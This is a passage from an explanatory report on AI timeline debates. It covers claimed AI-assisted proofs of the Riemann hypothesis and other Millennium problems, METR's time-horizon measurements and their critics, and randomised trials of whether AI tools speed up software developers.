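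Three weeks later OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory is consistent and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the theory's consistency. On 10 November, five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that OpenAI had not published the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists did not claim to understand fully.

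### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. If he was right, the formula that estimates the number of primes below any given point has the smallest possible error.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a weaker result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which Claude had found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company said then that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, and wrote that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He had chosen the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version that he understood.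 Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude then supplied key steps and that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in those parts of the argument.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which sets out four checks:

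- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of these come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false result.

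Sutherland kept a public log of the checks. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), by 22 November all 175,187 modules had compiled and the independent checkers had found no errors, but Lean's own kernel was still rechecking the full export. Alpöge's library also includes a claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers Dirichlet's wider family of functions, but the joint statement certified only the classical hypothesis.

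There is very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but no explanation yet that a mathematician can read. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge's description of the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and reports that the 250,000-page write-up he had mentioned was a joke. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi. Clay's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided on a prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

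Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a 79-page paper on 20 November, claiming that a fluid can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, a case OpenAI had left open. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked it.

### Work that a computer can check

The long-timeline camp's best explanation of these results starts from how companies train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success, so it needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. In July 2025 Jason Wei, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. The tasks best suited to this training have an agreed right answer and can be checked in seconds, thousands of attempts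 at a time. Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument that autumn. Mathematics suits this kind of training almost perfectly, and so does much of programming.

A checker also helps after training. Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%,

and Lean will pick out the right one. Without a checker, the same system produces 5,000 arguments, about five of them correct, and nobody knows which. A company that asks this system for business advice and follows the first answer gets good advice one time in a thousand.

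Most professional work has no such checker. A firm may need three years to learn whether a strategy worked, and it cannot rerun those years with a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same contrast between AlphaZero and self-driving cars, and language models have so far done worse on tasks that call for judgment. Even in mathematics, no program can check whether a proof explains anything, and in September and November the models produced proofs that were very probably correct and almost unreadable. Anthropic did make the Riemann proof far shorter within a week, but length is something a program can measure.

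The short-timeline camp can reply that not all of these successes relied on a formal checker. When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, he stressed that multi-page proofs are hard to verify and that training a model to write them had meant going beyond clear-cut rewards. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote their proof before Astra put it into Lean. Most of the October results had no Lean version when OpenAI published them, and only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn in the first days, though few people can have read the rest closely by then. If models can learn to judge a long argument in English, they may also be able to learn to judge a legal brief or a research plan.

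OpenAI has not said how it trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how far the training went beyond automatic checks. A proof in English is also easier to judge than a business plan, because experts who read a proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it is right.

Some short-timeline readers accept this argument but deny that it implies a long timeline, because much of AI research can also be checked. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss or whether new code runs faster. If reinforcement learning works wherever a computer can score the results, AI research may be among the next fields to be automated, and the feedback loop in *AI 2027* requires little more than that. Long-timeline readers answer that somebody still has to choose which experiments are worth the computing power, and that the results of that choice may take months to appear.

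The two camps therefore disagree about how far skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't settle that. Someone who already expected AI to solve famous open problems within a few years because proofs are checkable has no reason to change their timeline now. Few people can claim to have expected this. Researchers stated the verification rule more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, but the survey respondents, who also knew that proofs are checkable, still put such a result three decades away.

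### Predictions that failed

Most failed forecasts about mathematics underestimated the speed of progress, and they came from both camps. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict what happened. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Todd recalls that Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Tao expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to take AI several years, but they took less than two. The companies were surprised too. In The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's Noam Brown said of the Millennium problems that "we didn't expect it to solve any". Anthropic's doubts about the Riemann hypothesis lasted about three months.

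The short-timeline camp's worst mistake was claiming too much too early. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's well-known list. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post. People were right to dismiss the claim, but anyone who concluded that AI would not soon solve open problems was proved wrong within a year.

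OpenAI's model could build on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s for one half of the Yang–Mills problem. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, thinks ten people like Balaban would have solved that half by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the other half, the absence of massless particles, and now guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

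## The growing length of tasks AI agents complete

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI in units of ordinary work. It is the length of the longest tasks that an agent (a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it.

METR's chart of time horizons became the short-timeline camp's most widely shared evidence. AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes that judgment and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

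### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

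METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks, totaling roughly 2,500 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. METR left out failed attempts, which made up almost half of all attempts on the longer tasks. For 21 tasks it had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

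Then each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every run as a success or a failure. From these results it fitted a curve for each agent that predicts the probability of success, *p*, on a task of any length:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped curve Epoch AI also uses for its index. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%.

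Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for five hours. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

In December 2025 METR announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

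Those two numbers determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So

β × ln(289 ÷ 27) = 1.386, which gives β ≈ 0.585.

With that slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.944. Dividing that by the slope, 0.585, gives about 5.03, so the task has to be roughly 1/150 as long as 289 minutes, or about two minutes.

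| Success rate | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | the same curve, extended |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | the same curve, extended |

The last two rows are extrapolations and are not reliable predictions. One of the paper's main authors explained why in a note for METR about nine months after the paper came out. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each length band, and METR's suite had fewer than that in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken, a perfect agent scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. Its 95% horizon also comes out as zero if slightly more than 5% are broken, and the audits of other coding tests found far higher shares of broken tasks.

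Another weakness of the curve is that it has only two adjustable numbers. If a new model does better on the longest tasks and equally well on the short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% success at a shorter task length than before. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.5's poor 80% figure.

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work that a task contains, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, which would make it 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and Claude Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

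Differences between tasks of similar length help explain the flatter curve. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent.

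### The trend and its revisions

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They were more confident in this growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate hardly changes.

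They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs.

The paper already suggested that growth had sped up in 2024, though this was based on only seven frontier models. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and about 3 hours on the new one.

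METR then found that it had misapplied regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme. In March, it reported that correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 2026 pace, so the correction did not change the overall picture. METR added that its results were becoming more sensitive to such fitting choices as models approached the top of the task suite.

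In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Six months later it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. They estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

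It is harder to say how much of the acceleration is real. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein had urged people to believe the warnings about noise. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it would have reached about 5 hours by February 2026, at the bottom of that interval. A faster trend is therefore likely but not certain, and the longer tasks in the November suite make it more likely. Most of the longest tasks in the older suites had no measured human times, so researchers estimated them. If those estimates were consistently too high or too low, METR misjudged the speed-up in 2025, and testing more models can't remove that doubt.

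Nobody who expected the trend to flatten soon after March 2025 has been proved right. The paper's own central forecast also looks too slow.

### How the short side extends the line

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, 167 hours, as the horizon to forecast. Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks would be better than them at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to become useful after roughly a month. If the seven-month trend held, AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks around mid-2029. On the faster trend, Kwa and colleagues thought 2027, or even late 2026, was possible.

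A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a month of work, which would take about a year from the spring of 2026 if each doubling took 3.6 months. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Todd used an Anthropic index to estimate that the strongest models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours by November 2026. Reaching a month from there would take another two to two and a half doublings.

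Many in the short-timeline camp also expect the doublings to get faster. A METR author thinks there is a good argument for this. An AGI could do a task of any length that a person can, so its horizon would be infinite, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. A person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year one, and an agent that has learned to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes might also find each further doubling easier. AI that speeds up AI research would also make the doublings faster.

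How much this argument matters depends on how long a horizon AGI needs. The table assumes a starting horizon of 16 hours and a next doubling that takes four months. It shows how many months it would take to reach longer horizons under three assumptions about the doublings after that.

| Each doubling takes | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | A 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
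|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| the same time | 14 | 28 | 49 |
| 10% more time than the last | 15 | 38 | 89 |

For a month-long horizon, the three assumptions give nearly the same date, so the choice among them matters little to a reader who thinks a month is enough. For a career-long horizon, the slowest case takes three times as long as the fastest, and in the fastest case the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. METR's author makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Changing only the number that sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

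The data do little to distinguish these cases. METR compared several curves with the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a fixed date. The later speed-up matches what the short-timeline camp expected, but it also fits a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the possibility Ord raised about reasoning models.

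### The long side's objections

The most common objection is that a 50% success rate is useless to an employer. A METR researcher partly agrees, since some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than four hours. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can automate either, because an agent that fails half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

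Requiring a higher success rate shortens the measured time horizon, but doesn't by itself slow its growth. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 later did no better than its predecessors at 80%, and for a few months growth at that level seemed to have stalled. Then, by Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80%, nearly nine times Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. METR's warning about noise applies to this result too, but the result makes a stall at 80% unlikely.

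The small number of long tasks is a stronger objection. When METR reported Claude Opus 4.5's result, its test suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little sense in caring whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another, a comparison people make on social media when METR adds a point to its chart.

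In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

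This undermines some of METR's figures more than others. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes and the two-minute extrapolation for 95% both lie in the flat stretch, where a tiny change in success rate moves the horizon a long way. It also makes GPT-4's and o1's horizons harder to compare. But it gives little support to the view that recent progress is an illusion. Models crossed most of the flat stretch, where doubling is easier, between March 2023 and December 2024, when the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes and doubled about every six months. Over the next fourteen months it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months even though each doubling is harder in that range. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the speed-up is larger than METR's chart suggests.

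### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges in its paper. A program has to be able to score each task, so none leaves much room for judgment about what a good result would be. No task involves working with or against other people or agents, and few require economising on a scarce resource or carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles.

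Kwa and colleagues tried to test whether the first problem mattered by rating their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar speed on both. This suggests that messiness does not much change the rate of improvement, though even the messiest task in the suite was scored automatically. METR's later work on code that passes its tests but is not fit to merge found a larger gap.

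Horizons also differ between kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen and clicking, because models interpret images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. METR's author wrote that he still did not know why.

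He listed these limits because he thought many people overstated the precision of the horizons and drew conclusions the evidence didn't support. Both camps can cite the note. Long-timeline readers can quote the error bars, the differences between domains and his warning that nobody really knows what a months-long horizon would mean. All of METR's tasks at the time were self-contained, while most projects that take a person months involve other people, so a three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. Short-timeline readers can quote the conclusion he still stood by, that the horizon had doubled every six or seven months over several years and that the errors were small compared with the roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths. He added that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the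 paper, doubling every three and a half months.

### Tests of judgment

The November update included tasks meant to measure some of what the earlier suites left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

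METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that a program cannot check, such as choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. But he thought a fuller understanding would need much more research.

The update gave the long-timeline camp its clearest support so far from METR's data. The rule that AI learns fastest where success is easy to check predicts this pattern of rapid growth on coding tasks and weak results on judgment. The result is less useful for forecasting because, as with ARC-AGI-3, a low score on a new test is weak evidence of how soon models will do better. METR's researchers also judged by their own standards, and scores based on a few experts' opinions are harder to compare across years than counts of passed tests.

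### The same curve, opposite conclusions

Most people who argue about METR's chart accept that it rises steeply. They disagree about how long a task AGI should be able to do and how METR's hours compare with hours of real work.

The first disagreement explains why some readers see a deadline in 2027 and others don't. Those who accept Ngo's reasoning need a horizon of about a month. Readers who think of a job as years of accumulated knowledge, relationships and responsibility may want a horizon measured in years, or may doubt that any number of self-contained tasks adds up to a job. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the suite in May 2026, one excited post claimed that AI was "taking off". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* focused instead on whether companies would let the agents act alone.

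The second disagreement begins with who counts as a skilled human. METR timed contractors who had never seen the code before, because the agents hadn't either. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. A 16-hour horizon therefore corresponds to roughly one to three hours of an experienced employee's work on familiar code.

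Both sides accept that such a gap exists. A fixed gap only delays the forecast. An error by a factor of 18 delays it by about four doublings, or 15 months at the recent pace, so short-timeline forecasters don't find the objection very troubling. Naam grants that even a hundredfold error amounts to only seven doublings, but he argues that the gap is growing. He estimates that the strongest agents complete real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

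If Naam is right about the growth, the seven-doubling gap never closes, and METR's curve can't predict when anything will happen outside its own test suite. His evidence covers four months at one company, and his 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more optimistic about the same work, reporting that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, twice the share in March.

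## Trials of whether AI speeds up software developers

METR's time horizons describe agents working alone on tasks that a program can score. In early 2025, METR also ran an experiment on whether developers finish their ordinary work sooner when allowed to use AI. The result seemed to contradict the time horizons, and sceptics soon contrasted the two.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including the Haskell compiler and scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. According to Becker, the participants ranked about third among their projects' contributors.

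Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase by making code wordier or by breaking one job into several. METR's developers defined each task before the coin flip, so neither effect could distort the comparison.

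On tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. They reported their own times, which METR checked against screen recordings.

METR estimated the effect from the equation

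log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε.

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. α is a constant, δ measures how closely actual times followed the forecasts, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The estimate of β was about 0.17. Since e^0.17 is about 1.19, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing average times directly gives 34%, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder.

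| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is much more certain than the slowdown, whose confidence interval nearly reaches zero. METR (2025) said it considered leading with the gap for that reason. Many of its researchers also thought AI was improving quickly and suspected that other developers or later models would do better. METR led with the slowdown anyway, partly because hiding it would have misled readers if those researchers were wrong.

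### Where the time went

Developers allowed to use AI could always choose not to, so permission alone should not have slowed them down. METR used interviews, surveys and recordings to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence either way on the other ten.

One of the five factors was overoptimism, since developers who think AI saves time go on using it when it doesn't. They also knew their projects so well that explaining a task could take longer than doing it, and the projects were large and complicated enough that the models worked poorly on them. Much of the important information about the projects wasn't written down. One developer said the model had no information showing that a particular line of code had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. Finally, the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted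 fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of them read every line that AI wrote. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

Some critics thought the developers used the tools badly, since only 44% had tried Cursor before. METR found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with it. One developer with more experience than that had been about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the critics. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had more than 100 hours of practice. Including that developer's tasks lowered the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. With only two such developers, the trial provides almost no evidence about heavy users.

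After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some had told METR that work felt easier with AI, so they may have been trading speed for ease. That would also help explain why they thought they were working faster than they were.

### What each side made of it

Sceptics took the trial to mean that reported gains are illusory and that benchmark scores do not carry over to real work. Fortune presented it as a challenge to the dominant story that AI makes workplaces more efficient. In Bucknell University's *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, a commentator wanted the chief executives of the AI companies to read the paper, because those executives were counting on AI to shrink their workforces. Second Thoughts (2025) concluded only that the tools did not yet serve at least one group of developers.

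People who expected rapid progress answered that the tools were already old, that the developers knew the code they were editing unusually well, and that there were only 16 of them. METR had already acknowledged all three limits. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and METR warned in the paper that AI might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

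Because the sample was small and the interval starts at a 2% slowdown, the evidence that AI slowed even these developers is thin, and one of METR's alternative methods gave a somewhat wider interval. But the whole interval lies far from the 20% time saving the developers reported, so their impressions were almost certainly wrong. The trial could not test whether the same holds for beginners or for small new projects.

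### Reconciling the trial with the benchmarks

In its time-horizon work, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports the experiment, described earlier, in which the model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts but none of the reviewed code was fit to merge. The 18 tasks came from two of the projects in the trial and had taken their human authors 1.3 hours on average, so the 38% pass rate is close to what the time horizon predicts, and the code fell short on the work that benchmarks don't score.

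METR roughly estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these changes ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Even 42 minutes is little more than half of 1.3 hours, so cleaning up the agent's code can't by itself explain why developers lost time. The estimates did not come from the projects' maintainers, however, and the developers in the trial also had to write instructions, wait for the agent, and decide whether to keep its code.

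Becker offers further explanations in his talk. He suggests that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before a developer could accept its work without checking it carefully, though the trial did not measure that threshold. Tasks also depend on one another, and if a developer has to understand exactly how the AI did one before starting the next, doing both personally may be quicker. METR also puts a lot of resources into getting the best out of a model when it measures time horizons, and Cursor may not have gotten as much out of the same models.

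### A follow-up that developers would not join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
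| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the same post, METR said that it did not trust these numbers. Many developers now refused to do half their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. Others joined but held back some tasks; in a survey, 30% to 50% said they had done this. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another accepted every task but finished none of those that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away.

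Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the long task from the study, METR measures no effect. METR thought such omissions affected only a minority of tasks and developers but probably made the measured speed-up too small.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-examines the data and estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%. The estimate rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains among the missing tasks and developers.

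Both camps used the flawed trial anyway. Some people posted that METR had now found an 18% boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not said this and had been unable to complete a reliable experiment. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly denied that METR's method had failed and took the developers' refusal as a sign of where the profession was heading. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) made a stronger claim than the February post, that the new data suggested recent models caused "material acceleration", though it also called the method unreliable.

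The refusals are weaker evidence than O'Reilly's commentary implies. They show that developers believed AI helped them a great deal, but developers who believed this in the first trial were wrong. The refusals also fit the idea that people prefer easier work. Still, Bowley's complaint is not enough to support the claim that AI slows developers down. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the change between the first trial and the second at more than two standard errors, for both returning and new developers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The known selection problems also mostly make the gains look smaller. Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown to describe current tools is using a result that METR has told people to treat as out of date. The first result spread more widely than the update, though. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*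 (2026) is by a blogger who remembered the first result being "all over the place" but discovered the update months late.

### Studies that found gains

Several earlier experiments had found that AI helps. In one, developers who built a simple web server finished 56% faster, but that is a textbook exercise, common in language models' training data. In a larger experiment, Borg and colleagues (2025) asked participants, nearly all of them professionals, to add a feature to a web application. Those who used AI took 30.7% less time at the median. New participants then extended the finished programs without AI and found code written with AI no harder or easier to work on, so the time saved didn't obviously lead to extra maintenance later.

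The strongest early evidence came from randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, where Zheyuan Cui and colleagues compared developers with and without access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed 26% more pull requests, and less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues pointed out that the number of pull requests can grow without more work getting done. The larger gains for less experienced developers still fit Becker and colleagues' own result, because experts working in familiar code had the least to gain.

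Studies of everyday work differ widely in their results. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in more than 30 million changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had publicly told its developers to double their output. By April 2026 they were opening 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, and developers reached double only after about nine months with AI tools. Such a target can encourage developers to split their work into smaller pull requests, so the study looked for signs of this. Output hardly changed when the company gave the order and rose only as each developer began to use AI.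 The number of lines changed rose 2.2-fold, more than the number of pull requests, so the average pull request did not shrink. Pull requests that added features rose 2.1-fold, and those that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold.

These checks make gaming an unlikely explanation for most of the rise, but they don't show that all of it was useful. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, although developers did not follow their AI-written changes with fixes unusually often. The developers were also working more. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. AI use was not randomly assigned, so early adopters may differ from other developers.

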